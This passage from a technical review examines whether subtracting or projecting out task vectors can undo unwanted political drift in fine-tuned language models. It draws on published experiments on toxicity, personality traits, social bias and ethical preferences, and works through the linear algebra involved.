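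*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing* (2025) comes closest to a theory of the repair. It analyses models of the form θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂ with a negative λ, which is the same as subtracting a separate vector from a fine-tuned model. Under its unlearning theorem, the edit can remove the second task and keep the first if the tasks are irrelevant to each other or contradictory. For irrelevant tasks, the range of λ that works includes zero, so the model needs no repair. The theorem gives no guarantee for tasks that pull the model in the same direction, as a right-leaning tax stance and a general right-leaning ideology do.

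### Less toxic text from GPT-2

In the best-known experiment on negation in a language model, Ilharco and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. They first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on highly toxic posts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. A classifier labeled 57% of the fine-tuned model's outputs as toxic. The researchers then subtracted this model's task vector from the original GPT-2 and compared the result with several alternatives. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

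| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | more than 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had no effect, so the reduction depended on the direction of the edit. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the toxic comments less probable, and it destroyed the model's ability to write. Negation probably did less damage because the vector came from ordinary training, which had produced a working model with a perplexity of 16.6. Negation also did better on both measures than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments.

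Reducing toxicity was an easier problem than removing political drift, because a classifier can recognise toxic wording fairly easily and any text without it counts as a success. In a test of a thousand outputs, the number of toxic ones fell from about 48 to about 8. Perplexity on Wikipedia can show a loss of fluency, but not whether the edit also changed the model's opinions.

The same researchers subtracted task vectors from image models, where the tasks had less in common. For the largest CLIP model they tested, average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Most of the task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another. The main exceptions were vectors for similar tasks, such as two that involve recognising digits. Vectors for two political issues with the same slant would probably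 overlap too, which would make it harder to remove one without affecting the other.

### Personality traits that do not reverse

Personality is a closer parallel to ideology than toxicity is, because it affects answers on many subjects. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, towards a high and a low level of each of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using 10,000 dialogues each time. They then interviewed the models with questions from a personality inventory, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5.

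Adding a vector gave smooth control over a trait. As the scaling factor increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the trait score rose with it (correlation above 0.9). The two agreeableness vectors could move the score anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.9. This suggests that a developer could adjust the strength of a trained political stance in a similar way.

Subtraction was much less predictable. If "high" and "low" were opposite directions in the weights, subtracting a "low openness" vector should make the model more open than the base. The table gives the scores for all four edits, each at full strength.

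| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| "High" vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| "Low" vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| "High" vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| "Low" vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

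All five scores in the bottom row, where Sun and colleagues subtracted a "low" vector, are below the base model's, although they write that the subtraction increased the score. The scores are higher only than those of the models with a "high" vector subtracted.

The researchers' explanation is that all ten vectors also contain the ability to converse naturally and express feelings, so subtracting any of them weakens this ability as well as the trait. The edited models gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", and the vectors overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities above 0.3 (0 means at right angles and 1 means pointing the same way).

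The figures in the table fit this explanation. Suppose the "high" vector is a shared part plus a trait part, and the "low" vector is the shared part minus the trait part. If their effects on the scores add, averaging the scores of the two subtracted models cancels the trait part's effect and leaves the shared part's. For openness the average is 2.86, so removing the shared part lowers the score by 1.38 points. The trait part shifts it by only 0.58 in either direction. The shared part has the larger effect for all five traits, though only slightly for extraversion.

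But the same calculation shows that effects do not simply add. If removing the shared part lowers openness by 1.38, adding it should raise it, yet the two models with added vectors average 3.53, which is also below the base. The scale's upper limit cannot explain this, because adding the "low" vector lowered openness to 2.06, when the calculation predicts about 5.

A political vector would probably also have a shared part, such as a willingness to voice opinions, which Terry's sports-team models may have learned. Subtracting that part might make a model decline to take sides, which would remove the target stance along with the drift.

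### How far negation has reduced social bias

Stereotypes about social groups are another useful comparison because they also appear across many subjects. In *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on stereotyped sentences and toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so an unbiased model scores 0.5.

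With a scaling factor of 0.6, the bias score fell from 0.667 to 0.588. Dige and colleagues describe this as an 11.8% reduction, but an unbiased model would score 0.5, so the edit removed 47% of the bias. Perplexity rose only from 8.79 to 8.89, and accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 59.2% to 57.1%. At full strength, accuracy fell to 52.4%, so removing more of the bias would have reduced the model's ability much more.

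The edit also reduced bias in categories that the researchers say the training data did not cover. Llama-2's score for age stereotypes, for example, fell from 0.747 to 0.681. The researchers report improvements in every category for all four models they tested, but in their figures the score for disability stereotypes in OPT 2.7B, a model from Meta, rose from 0.723 to 0.754. In the smaller OPT 1.3B, the nationality score went from 0.602 to 0.486, slightly past neutral.

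This kind of spillover would help repair political drift, because a vector built from a few issues might also reduce drift on issues that nobody tested. It would also make the target stance harder to protect, because subtracting v could change the model's answers on taxation even if the data used to build v left taxation out.

In *Bias Vector*, Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024) used the same approach on BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three older models that learned by filling in missing words. They measured the strength of associations, such as between women and the arts, where zero means no association. A vector trained on stereotypes about race, gender, profession and religion together reduced the average strength from about 0.69 to 0.52. After ordinary fine-tuning, the edited models did as well as the originals on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

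Vectors trained on a single category did much less, and the gender vector even raised ALBERT's average from 0.675 to 0.736. Training set size may explain part of the difference, since the gender set had 996 sentences and the combined set had 8,498. With the same number of passes through the data, the combined vector took more than eight times as many training steps and was probably larger.

Shirafuji and colleagues also found that a model can look unbiased because it has stopped working. When they multiplied the combined vector by 100, BERT could no longer distinguish stereotyped sentences from their opposites. Its bias measure fell to 0.202, but its average GLUE score also fell, from 0.776 to 0.367.

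Subtracting several vectors can also remove the same thing more than once. Shirafuji and colleagues give the example of "Engineers are male", a stereotype about both profession and gender. Subtracting a profession vector and then a gender vector would remove the overlap twice. The same problem would arise if a developer subtracted one vector for each issue on which a model had drifted and those vectors shared an ideology component. The model could then overshoot its original positions and lean the other way.

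Task arithmetic can also help some groups and harm others. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) found this in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* when they added vectors to hate-speech classifiers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B separately on posts about different social groups and computed a vector for each group. Adding all the gender vectors at moderate to full strength kept accuracy similar to ordinary fine-tuning and reduced differences between groups in how often the classifier flagged posts and how often it made mistakes.

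Adding a single group's vector to an already fine-tuned classifier had mixed results. The vector for men reduced the average differences between groups, while the vector for women tended to worsen the fairness measures for men. The Native American vector increased the average differences even though accuracy hardly changed. These experiments added vectors to classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about subtracting an ideology.

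### Vectors that go stale

Developers often train a model in stages, and subtracting the task vector from one stage may not undo that stage once the model has been trained further. Suppose a developer trains a stance into a model, saves the task vector, and then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Subtracting the saved vector will not give the model that would have existed without the stance, because the refusal training started from weights that included the stance and may have changed them differently than it would have changed the original weights.

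Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, works this out for models that first learned private facts and then learned to refuse questions about them. Let u be the vector for the private facts, and let T(θ) be the weights that the refusal training produces when it starts from θ. The finished model is T(θ₀ + u), and the goal is T(θ₀), a model with the refusals but without the facts. For a small u,

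T(θ₀ + u) ≈ T(θ₀) + Ju,

where J is a matrix that describes how the later training transforms a small difference in the starting weights. The right thing to subtract is therefore Ju. Subtracting u works only if the later training left the difference as it was. If the training changed its direction, no scaling factor can fix the edit, because scaling changes only the length of u.

Sweeney estimated Ju by running the refusal training again, starting from θ₀ − u. The corrected edit used this estimate and an additional scaling factor. Sweeney compared it with plain subtraction in twenty trials on each of three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and measured how strongly the edited model preferred refusing to answering, on a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is the model that never learned the facts. The corrected edit scored higher in all 60 trials, by 0.33 to 0.44 on average, and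 hid the facts about as well as plain subtraction did.

The experiments involve invented secrets and refusals, but the mathematical argument does not depend on what the model learned, so it should also apply to a political stance that a developer wants to weaken after later training. The correction requires the earlier weights and a repeat of the later training with the same data and settings. The original developer may have the earlier weights, data and settings, but someone who has only downloaded the finished weights usually will not.

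## Estimating an ideology component in the weights

Subtracting a separate vector v can repair a drifted model only if v resembles the part of the update that causes the drift. That part is the ideology component, if there is one. It is a weight change that appears regardless of which political issue the training data covers and moves answers on many issues in the same political direction.

A simplified account of fine-tuning shows how a researcher could look for it. Suppose one copy of a model trains on right-leaning answers about issue i, and another copy trains on left-leaning answers to the same questions. Their task vectors are

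τᵢ(right) = fᵢ + sᵢ + c

τᵢ(left) = fᵢ − sᵢ − c.

Here fᵢ is what both copies learn, such as answer length and format. The stance on issue i is sᵢ, and c is the ideology component, which has no subscript because it is the same for every issue. Real training also adds random variation, and left and right training need not be mirror images. Researchers can't observe the three parts separately, so they have to combine several models to isolate c.

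### Half the difference between opposed models

The simplest combination is half the difference between the two task vectors:

dᵢ = (τᵢ(right) − τᵢ(left)) / 2 = sᵢ + c.

The shared learning fᵢ cancels out, which matters because fᵢ can be large, as it seems to have been in Sun and colleagues' personality vectors. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, found signs of it in writing style too. They trained pairs of LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B for opposite ends of five styles, such as formal and informal or polite and impolite. Opposite weight changes would give a cosine similarity close to −1 within each pair, but most of the adapters were roughly at right angles to one another, and some opposite pairs overlapped more than unrelated styles did. The researchers attribute this overlap to similar training data.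 The simple and complex adapters, the only pair trained on two different datasets, overlapped least.

For two task vectors of equal length with cosine similarity ρ, the shared part makes up (1 + ρ)/2 of the squared length and the opposed part makes up (1 − ρ)/2. The two parts are equal when the vectors are at right angles, and the shared part rises to 65% at a similarity of 0.3, which Sun and colleagues' vectors exceeded. Subtracting only a vector from right-leaning training could therefore remove more of what the model learned about format than of what it learned about politics.

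With LoRA adapters, both runs should start from the same random values of A. An adapter responds only to the input patterns in the rows of A, so two runs that start from different values could look unrelated even after training on the same data.

If the drifted model has learned right-leaning answers about taxation, one extra run on left-leaning answers is enough to compute the half-difference for taxation, s + c. However, subtracting this removes the target stance together with the drift. A half-difference for another issue, such as immigration, takes two extra runs and leaves the tax-specific part alone, but it contains the immigration stance as well as c. Subtracting it would therefore push the model too far left on immigration.

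### Combining several issues

Averaging the half-differences over m issues other than the target dilutes each issue's own stance:

d̄ = c + (1/m) Σ sᵢ.

If the sᵢ are orthogonal and equally long, averaging five of them leaves a remainder 45% as long as a single sᵢ. When c is as long as each sᵢ, the cosine similarity between the estimate and c rises from 0.71 with one issue to 0.91 with five. When c is only a third as long, it rises from 0.32 to 0.60, so a weak ideology component would still be hard to estimate.

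IdeoINST has six topics, so this construction takes ten extra training runs, one left and one right for each of the five non-target topics. Zhang and colleagues have already trained 48 models of this kind, with a left and a right version of four base models for each of the six topics. They compared the models' activations but not their weights.

The target issue has to be left out of the average because an average over all six topics would contain a sixth of the target's own stance, and subtracting it would remove that much. Related topics can still bring some of that stance back in. For example, IdeoINST's crime set includes a question about whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people, so answers from the race set could carry part of a stance on crime. Chen and colleagues' filter, which removed questions that touched other topics, would help here.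 Leaving out the target does not protect whatever c itself contributes to the target stance, which is the kind of reason v moved taxation by 0.3 points in the earlier example.

Using all five remaining topics to build the vector also leaves no unseen topic for measuring residual drift. The researcher can instead build the vector from four topics, test the repair on the fifth, such as immigration, and repeat this until each topic has been held out once. This takes no further training, because every average uses the same ten models.

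Singular value decomposition is another way to use the same ten models. The researcher stacks the half-differences as the rows of a matrix and finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length across all the rows, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. This requires only the inner products between pairs of rows, so it is feasible even for models with billions of weights. If, as in the simplified account, the sᵢ are all equally long and at right angles to one another and to c, the first direction is the same as the direction of the average.

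The decomposition also measures how much the issues share. With five unrelated half-differences of equal length, the leading direction would account for 20% of the total. If c were as long as each sᵢ, it would account for 60%, and if c were a third as long, 28%. One unusually long half-difference can dominate the result, so the researcher should first scale all five to the same length.

The decomposition also has the advantage that it can return more than one direction, and describing political drift may take at least two. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics answers in the tone of a chat assistant, and its Political Compass scores moved 9.8 points right on the economic axis but only about 2 points towards authoritarianism on the social axis. The model trained on country-music answers moved 11.8 points right and 14.2 points towards authoritarianism. If both changes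 came from one direction and the scores responded linearly, the ratio of social to economic movement would be the same in both models, but it was about 0.2 for the economics model and 1.2 for the music model. On the German Wahl-O-Mat, the economics model agreed most with the free-market FDP (77%) and much less with the AfD (50%), which was the music model's closest match.

Hu, Yang and colleagues likewise warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can conflate different concepts. But with only five half-differences, if we keep more directions, the later ones are likely to contain more random variation and more of the individual stances.

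### A vector built without extra training

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (September 2026) proposed a method that needs no fine-tuned models. It starts from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. To find the vector for a trait, they prompt the model to show the trait and to suppress it, and a judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit. The steering vector is the average activation over the remaining answers that show the trait minus the average over those that suppress it. This vector, scaled to length 1, is written s̄.

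The researchers then write this vector into a weight matrix W. They decompose W into input directions vₖ, output directions uₖ and strengths σₖ, so that W = Σ σₖuₖvₖᵀ. With μ as the average input to the matrix, the edited matrix is

W + α s̄gᵀ, where g = Σ sign(μ·vₖ) σₖvₖ.

For an input x, the edit adds α(g·x)s̄ to the output, so the output always moves along the steering direction by an amount that depends on x. The signs in g ensure that a positive α moves the average input towards the trait. The term s̄gᵀ has the same norm as W, so α sets the edit's size relative to W. A political version would use prompts for conservative and liberal answers on every issue except the target.

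Perin and colleagues tested the method on malice ("evil"), hallucination and sycophancy. When a system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be evil, the judge's score for that trait was 95.4. Subtracting the training-free vector reduced it to 0.5, compared with 8.6 for a task vector from ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 68%.

Subtracting the hallucination vector also reduced Llama's scores on other traits, with evil falling from 95.4 to 26.2 and sycophancy from 92.1 to 50.6. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, subtracting the hallucination vector reduced the evil score to 0.02, slightly below the 0.17 reached by subtracting the evil vector. The three traits may share a component, but the edit may also have made the models less responsive to the system prompts that elicited the traits.

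Using the method on a drifted model assumes that prompting and fine-tuning change a model in similar ways. This is doubtful for politics, because five right-leaning economics examples in a prompt left GPT-4.1's other positions almost unchanged, while fine-tuning moved them clearly to the right. A researcher could instead compare the activations of the drifted model and the base model on off-target questions. This also takes no extra training, but the difference would include changes in format as well as politics.

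The table compares the four constructions, assuming IdeoINST's six topics and a drifted model that already exists.

| Construction | Data | Extra training runs | Likely contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-difference on one non-target issue | Left and right answers to the same questions | 2 | That issue's own stance |
| Average over five non-target issues | The same for five issues | 10 | Remnants of five stances |
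| Leading singular vectors | The same for five issues | 10 | Random variation, especially in later directions |
| Training-free vector | Prompts for left and right answers, and a judge model | 0 | Tone and persona of the prompted answers |

### Neurons that respond to every political topic

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that political issues share something inside a model. They studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, where each neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. For each IdeoINST topic, they ran the left-tuned and right-tuned models on the same text and scored every neuron by the root mean square of the difference between its two activations:

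Sᵢ(t) = √(average over text positions of (aᵢ(right) − aᵢ(left))²).

They then selected the 5% of neurons with the highest scores for each topic. Neurons selected for all six topics are "general political neurons", and the rest of each topic's selection are "topic-specific". In all four models, about 4.35% of neurons were general and about 0.65% were topic-specific.

These percentages add up to 5% because of the cut-off, so they do not show that politics occupies 5% of a model. The overlap between topics is more informative. About 87% of the neurons selected for any one topic were also selected for the other five, whereas six random selections would share almost none.

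The selection rule probably makes this overlap look more political than it is. Some neurons have large activations on almost any text, and these would tend to score highly for any two models, even a pair trained on formal and casual writing. Squaring the difference also discards its sign, so a neuron still counts as general if its activation rises after right-leaning training on crime and falls after right-leaning training on race. A neuron selected for five of the six topics, however, counts as topic-specific.

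Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They recorded the chosen neurons' activations in a right-tuned model and inserted them into the base model as it wrote its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the general neurons moved answers to the right on all topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic mainly moved answers on that topic. Answers on other topics shifted slightly, which the researchers suggest may be because the topics overlap. They report the same pattern in the other three models.

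This makes it much harder to dismiss the general neurons as a by-product of the selection rule, but two doubts remain. First, the general set is nearly seven times as large as a topic-specific one, so some of its wider effect may come from its size. Zhang and colleagues compare the patched model with the unpatched base and the fine-tuned model, but they don't describe a comparison with an equally large random set. Second, as they describe the procedure, the activations for a question about race come from the model trained on race. Patching therefore shows that the same neurons carry the stance on each topic, but not that training on crime shifts answers about race through them. Their finding that freezing these neurons during training reduces drift is better evidence for that.

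Even a neuron that does carry ideology is not a weight direction. For a simple neuron with incoming weights w, input x and activation a = φ(w·x), a small change is approximately

Δa ≈ φ′(w·x)(Δw·x + w·Δx).

The term Δw·x comes from changes to the neuron's own weights, and w·Δx comes from changes in earlier layers. A neuron can therefore respond very differently after fine-tuning even if its own weights didn't change. Most of the neurons that Zhang and colleagues identified are in the top layers, where the effects of earlier changes can accumulate. Also, if training on two topics changes the same neuron's weights, it can change them in unrelated directions, because each neuron has thousands of incoming weights.

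### Left–right directions in the activations

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a political direction in the activations of models without political fine-tuning. They prompted three chat models to write statements in the names of 552 American politicians and recorded the outputs of the attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. For each head, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a left–right measure based on voting records.

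In each model, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores of held-out politicians. A probe that only told Democrats from Republicans could reach about 0.87, so this result is not evidence that the heads reflect differences within the parties. Probes fitted only to politicians also predicted the slant of news outlets, with a correlation of 0.80 in Llama-2-7B. Changing the activations along the probes' directions made the models' answers more liberal or more conservative.

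Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B using a difference of averages computed from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, much as Perin and colleagues do. The edit moved the model's Political Compass results as intended for all 11 wordings of the English prompt, and the directions from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But the intervention was heavy, changing a quarter of the model's attention heads. Steering to the left in Turkish made about 33 of the model's 62 answers unusable, compared with fewer than one before. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, argue that political directions differ between languages and need aligning before steering. An ideology component estimated from English data might therefore leave some drift in other languages.

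Tam compared two ways of finding a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. A trained probe ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, while a simple difference of averages did so 71.5% of the time. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension, which may be right. But a difference of averages can also do badly when there is a single political direction, if unrelated features such as topic vary a lot along the same direction. Gurgurov and colleagues' results suggest that a direction can steer a model well even if it is not the best for classifying text.

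Removing Tam's direction from the activations did not make the model neutral. For example, it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that partisan information may lie along other directions or reappear in later layers.

All these studies describe what a model already represents, not what fine-tuning changes. Training on tax answers might strengthen an existing left–right direction or change how later layers use it. A weight edit built from that direction could move the answers back by adding an opposing change without removing the original one.

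### When tone or persona looks like ideology

A half-difference cancels only what left and right training have in common. If the right-leaning answers are consistently more cautious or more formal, that difference stays in the estimate. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an IdeoINST example on fairness in the criminal justice system. The left-leaning answer (38 words) says outright that black people are treated less fairly, while the right-leaning one (63 words) concedes that there may be unfair treatment but warns against generalising. If many pairs were like this, a vector built from them would partly encode hedging.

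Tone can have a large effect. Graham and colleagues' academic-style economics answers moved GPT-4.1 less than half as far right on the Political Compass's economic axis as their assistant-style answers did.

Tam's partisan direction was learned from politicians' tweets, so it unsurprisingly also carries style and imitation. When Tam pushed the model left and right on the prompt "Repealing Obamacare would", both answers opposed repeal. The leftward answer quoted a Democratic senator, while the rightward one cited medical associations. When pushed right on Medicare for All, the model invented a quotation from a Republican congressman. Subtracting a vector like this could change how a model writes without restoring its positions.

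Some measures of success may also reflect vocabulary more than positions. *Steering Towards Fairness* scores answers by counting keywords, with "regulation" as left-leaning and "free market" as right-leaning, so an answer that attacks regulation would count as left-leaning. The paper reports that a steering vector combined from several layers reduced social bias by about 50% but economic bias by less than 5%. Given the scoring method, this difference may not indicate separate social and economic components.

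Better-matched data would reduce the problem. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes political personas that share a template, a length range and a second-person form across ideologies, with a neutral prompt of similar length as a control. Training answers could follow the same rules. Researchers can also test a direction on non-political questions. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) scores 84 prompts along Tam's partisan direction, including non-political ones such as a question about the best way to cook a steak.

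Matching the tone would still leave persona mixed in with ideology. A model may learn to write as a certain kind of person and take on that person's politics as part of the character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for broad harmful behaviour. Subtracting that persona might reduce the drift, but it could also change the model's manners, interests and confidence.

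### Drift without a shared weight direction

Off-target drift can occur without an ideology component in the weights. Under the linear approximation, a weight change δ shifts an answer f by δ·∇f. In a model with two weights, training on taxation might change the weights by (1, 0) and training on immigration by (0, 1). If the gradient for a question about policing is (1, 1), both kinds of training shift that answer equally, even though their task vectors are orthogonal and so share no component.

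In a model like this, subtracting the immigration vector would still push the policing answer back, but only by adding an opposite change. The change from the tax training would remain, and the immigration answers would shift too. Subtraction could therefore appear to work on the tested issues without identifying a common cause.

The cosine similarity between half-differences for different issues can distinguish these cases. In the simplified account, it equals ‖c‖²/(‖c‖² + ‖s‖²), which is 0 without an ideology component and 0.5 if c is as long as the issue-specific part s. Random variation lowers the similarity, so the researcher should also repeat the training on one issue with the examples in a different random order. If two runs on the same issue have a similarity of only 0.6, a similarity of 0.3 between issues is substantial.

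Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis give some reason to expect these similarities to be informative. In their style experiments, most adapters for different styles were nearly orthogonal, and adjusting one style had little effect on the others. The humour adapters overlapped most with the rest, especially the politeness adapter, and some of the other adapters also made the text more humorous. The experiments covered only style in a single model. They also compared whole adapters, so part of the overlap may come from the adapters learning a shared format.

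A small search of preprints in December 2026 found no such figure for political issues. It could be estimated for four base models from Zhang and colleagues' 48 models. The figure may differ between model families, and GPT-OSS may have no stable ideology component, because the political direction of its transfer changed with the subject.

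## Projecting the ideology component out of the update

To repair a model by negation, a developer has to choose how much of a vector to subtract. Projection calculates the amount from the drifted model's own update. If τ is the task vector and u is an estimate of the ideology component, the edited update is

τ' = τ − (τ·u / u·u) u,

and the repaired model has the weights θ₀ + τ'. The dot product τ·u multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The fraction is the number of copies of u that τ contains, and once the developer has subtracted them, τ' is at right angles to u.

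Projection depends only on the line along which u lies. Doubling u's length halves the fraction τ·u / u·u, and reversing u's sign reverses the fraction's sign, so τ' stays the same. Fixed-size negation, which subtracts βv for a chosen β, overshoots if βv is too long. If the update has no component along v, negation still pushes the model in the direction opposite to v, while projection would leave the update unchanged. For any single update, though, projection gives the same weights as negation along u with β = τ·u / u·u. Projection only sets the strength of the subtraction, so it doesn't help if u points in the wrong direction.

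Projection often removes less of the update than one might expect. The share of the update's squared length that it removes equals the squared cosine similarity between τ and u. At a similarity of 0.3, that share is 9%.

### Several directions and separate layers

If political drift takes more than one direction, the developer can put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U and compute

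τ' = τ − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀτ.

The term (UᵀU)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions, which avoids the double removal that can happen when a developer subtracts several vectors in turn. If the columns of U are orthonormal, as singular vectors are, the formula simplifies to τ − UUᵀτ. Each direction added to U can also remove more of the target stance.

A developer can also apply the formula separately to each weight matrix ℓ:

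τ'_ℓ = τ_ℓ − (τ_ℓ·u_ℓ / u_ℓ·u_ℓ) u_ℓ.

The whole-model version uses a single coefficient, so if τ overlaps positively with u in one layer and negatively by the same amount in another, the overlaps cancel and the edit removes nothing. The layer-by-layer version removes both overlaps, but it also removes more accidental overlap because it fits a separate coefficient for each of the model's hundreds of matrices.

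Working matrix by matrix is common in model merging. Crisostomi, for example, computes a separate singular value decomposition for each attention and feed-forward matrix. In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) work layer by layer instead. They measure how closely each layer of a fine-tuned model resembles an instruction-following vector, then shrink or drop the most similar layers of the task vector. They merged three versions of Gemma-2-9B, one tuned for maths, one for code and one to stop refusing harmful requests. Compared with plain addition, their method lowered perplexity from 11.9 to 10.4 and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3% on maths and from 61.6% to 62.8% on code. A political version could drop the layers that most resemble u, but it would also lose any part of the target stance in those layers.

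With LoRA adapters, the repaired update no longer fits in the original adapter. If τ has rank 64 and u is an average of ten other rank-64 adapters, τ' can have a rank of up to 704. The developer has to store it as a larger adapter or add it to the base weights.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose an update has only two coordinates, τ = (4, 3). The first affects only the stance on taxation, and the second is a general ideology component that affects every issue. The effect on taxation is the sum of the coordinates, 7, and the drift on other issues is the second coordinate, 3. The table shows the effects of several edits.

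| Edit | Resulting update | Effect on taxation | Target retention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 7 | 100% | 3 |
| Projection along (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 57% | 0 |
| The same, then scaled up by 1.75 | (7, 0) | 7 | 100% | 0 |
| Subtraction of (0, 5) | (4, −2) | 2 | 29% | −2 |
| Projection along (0.6, 0.8) | (1.12, −0.84) | 0.28 | 4% | −0.84 |

Even exact projection weakens the target stance, because the general ideology contributed three of the seven points on taxation. Scaling up the remaining update restores the stance without bringing back the drift. Subtracting (0, 5) makes the model drift the opposite way, because the vector has the right direction but is too long.

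In the last row, the estimate of the ideology component contains some of the tax stance. The estimate (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true direction, but projecting it out removes almost the entire stance and reverses the drift. Scaling up the resulting update by a factor of 25 would restore the effect on taxation, but the drift would then be −21, seven times as large as the original and in the opposite direction.

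Contamination from another issue does much less harm. With a third coordinate for a stance on immigration, τ becomes (4, 3, 0). An estimate of (0, 0.8, 0.6) again has a similarity of 0.8 with the true direction, and projecting it out leaves (4, 1.08, −1.44). Target retention is 73%, and 36% of the drift remains on issues other than immigration. It is therefore very important to leave the target issue out when estimating u.

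In this last case projection removes too little. In the simplified account of fine-tuning, it also removes too little when the direction is an average over five non-target issues. If the ideology component c is as long as each issue's own stance, projecting along the average leaves 17% of c. If c is only a third as long, it leaves 64%. The issue stances that remain in the average make it longer without increasing its overlap with τ, so the computed coefficient is too small.

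Subtracting the average without rescaling it would remove all of c, but would also push each of the five issues slightly the other way. This works only if the models used to build the average learned the ideology as strongly as the drifted model did. Projection is therefore useful when the ideology's direction is well estimated but its strength in the drifted model is unknown. When the ideology component is weak and the estimate is poor, a developer may do better by tuning β on a few held-out issues.

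Scaling up by 1.75 also assumes that effects add up, which held less well for Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' CLIP models at scaling factors above 1. It also magnifies any drift that the projection missed.

### Reversing an ethical preference

*Geometry of Values*, from September 2026, is the closest experiment to this kind of repair. It uses projection on models trained to prefer one ethical value over another. The researchers wrote 12,000 two-option dilemmas, divided equally among three conflicts: honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, and autonomy against honesty. In one dilemma, a teenager learns that a younger sibling is lying about finishing homework and has to decide whether to tell their parents. The researchers also translated the dilemmas from English into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese.

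The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B. Before training, both chose almost at random between the conflicting values and usually picked whichever option came first. After LoRA training on 3,200 dilemmas about one value conflict, they chose the option that fitted the trained preference more than 98% of the time. They did so more than 90% of the time on dilemmas written by people, so they had learned more than the wording of the generated examples.

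The researchers then tried to reverse the preference without training on the reversed answers. Subtracting the whole task vector from the base weights produced invalid, nonsensical responses. They argued that fine-tuning had taught the models both to follow the answer format and to prefer a value, and that the subtraction reversed both. Sun and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their personality results.

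The method that worked starts with two more models, trained on opposite preferences in a different conflict. To reverse a preference for honesty over justice, for example, the researchers could use one model that prefers justice to autonomy and another that prefers autonomy to justice. Averaging their task vectors cancels the opposed preferences and leaves an instruction vector i, which represents what both models learned about the task. With Δ as the task vector whose preference they want to reverse, they compute

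p = Δ − (Δ·i / i·i) i,

which is Δ without its instruction-following part. The new model has the weights θ₀ + γ₁i − γ₂p. It keeps the instruction-following part and reverses the rest. The researchers chose γ₁ and γ₂ by trying many values on a separate set of dilemmas, and the best ones were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8.

In the 1B model, the edited weights reached at least 93% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on justice against autonomy and at least 80% on the other two conflicts. In the 3B model, they reached about 97% or more in every case except honesty against justice in Hindi, where they reached 85%. These percentages slightly overstate performance, because guessing between two options already gives 50% accuracy. For example, 80% of a 98% accuracy is 78%, which is about 59% of the way from guessing to full fine-tuning.

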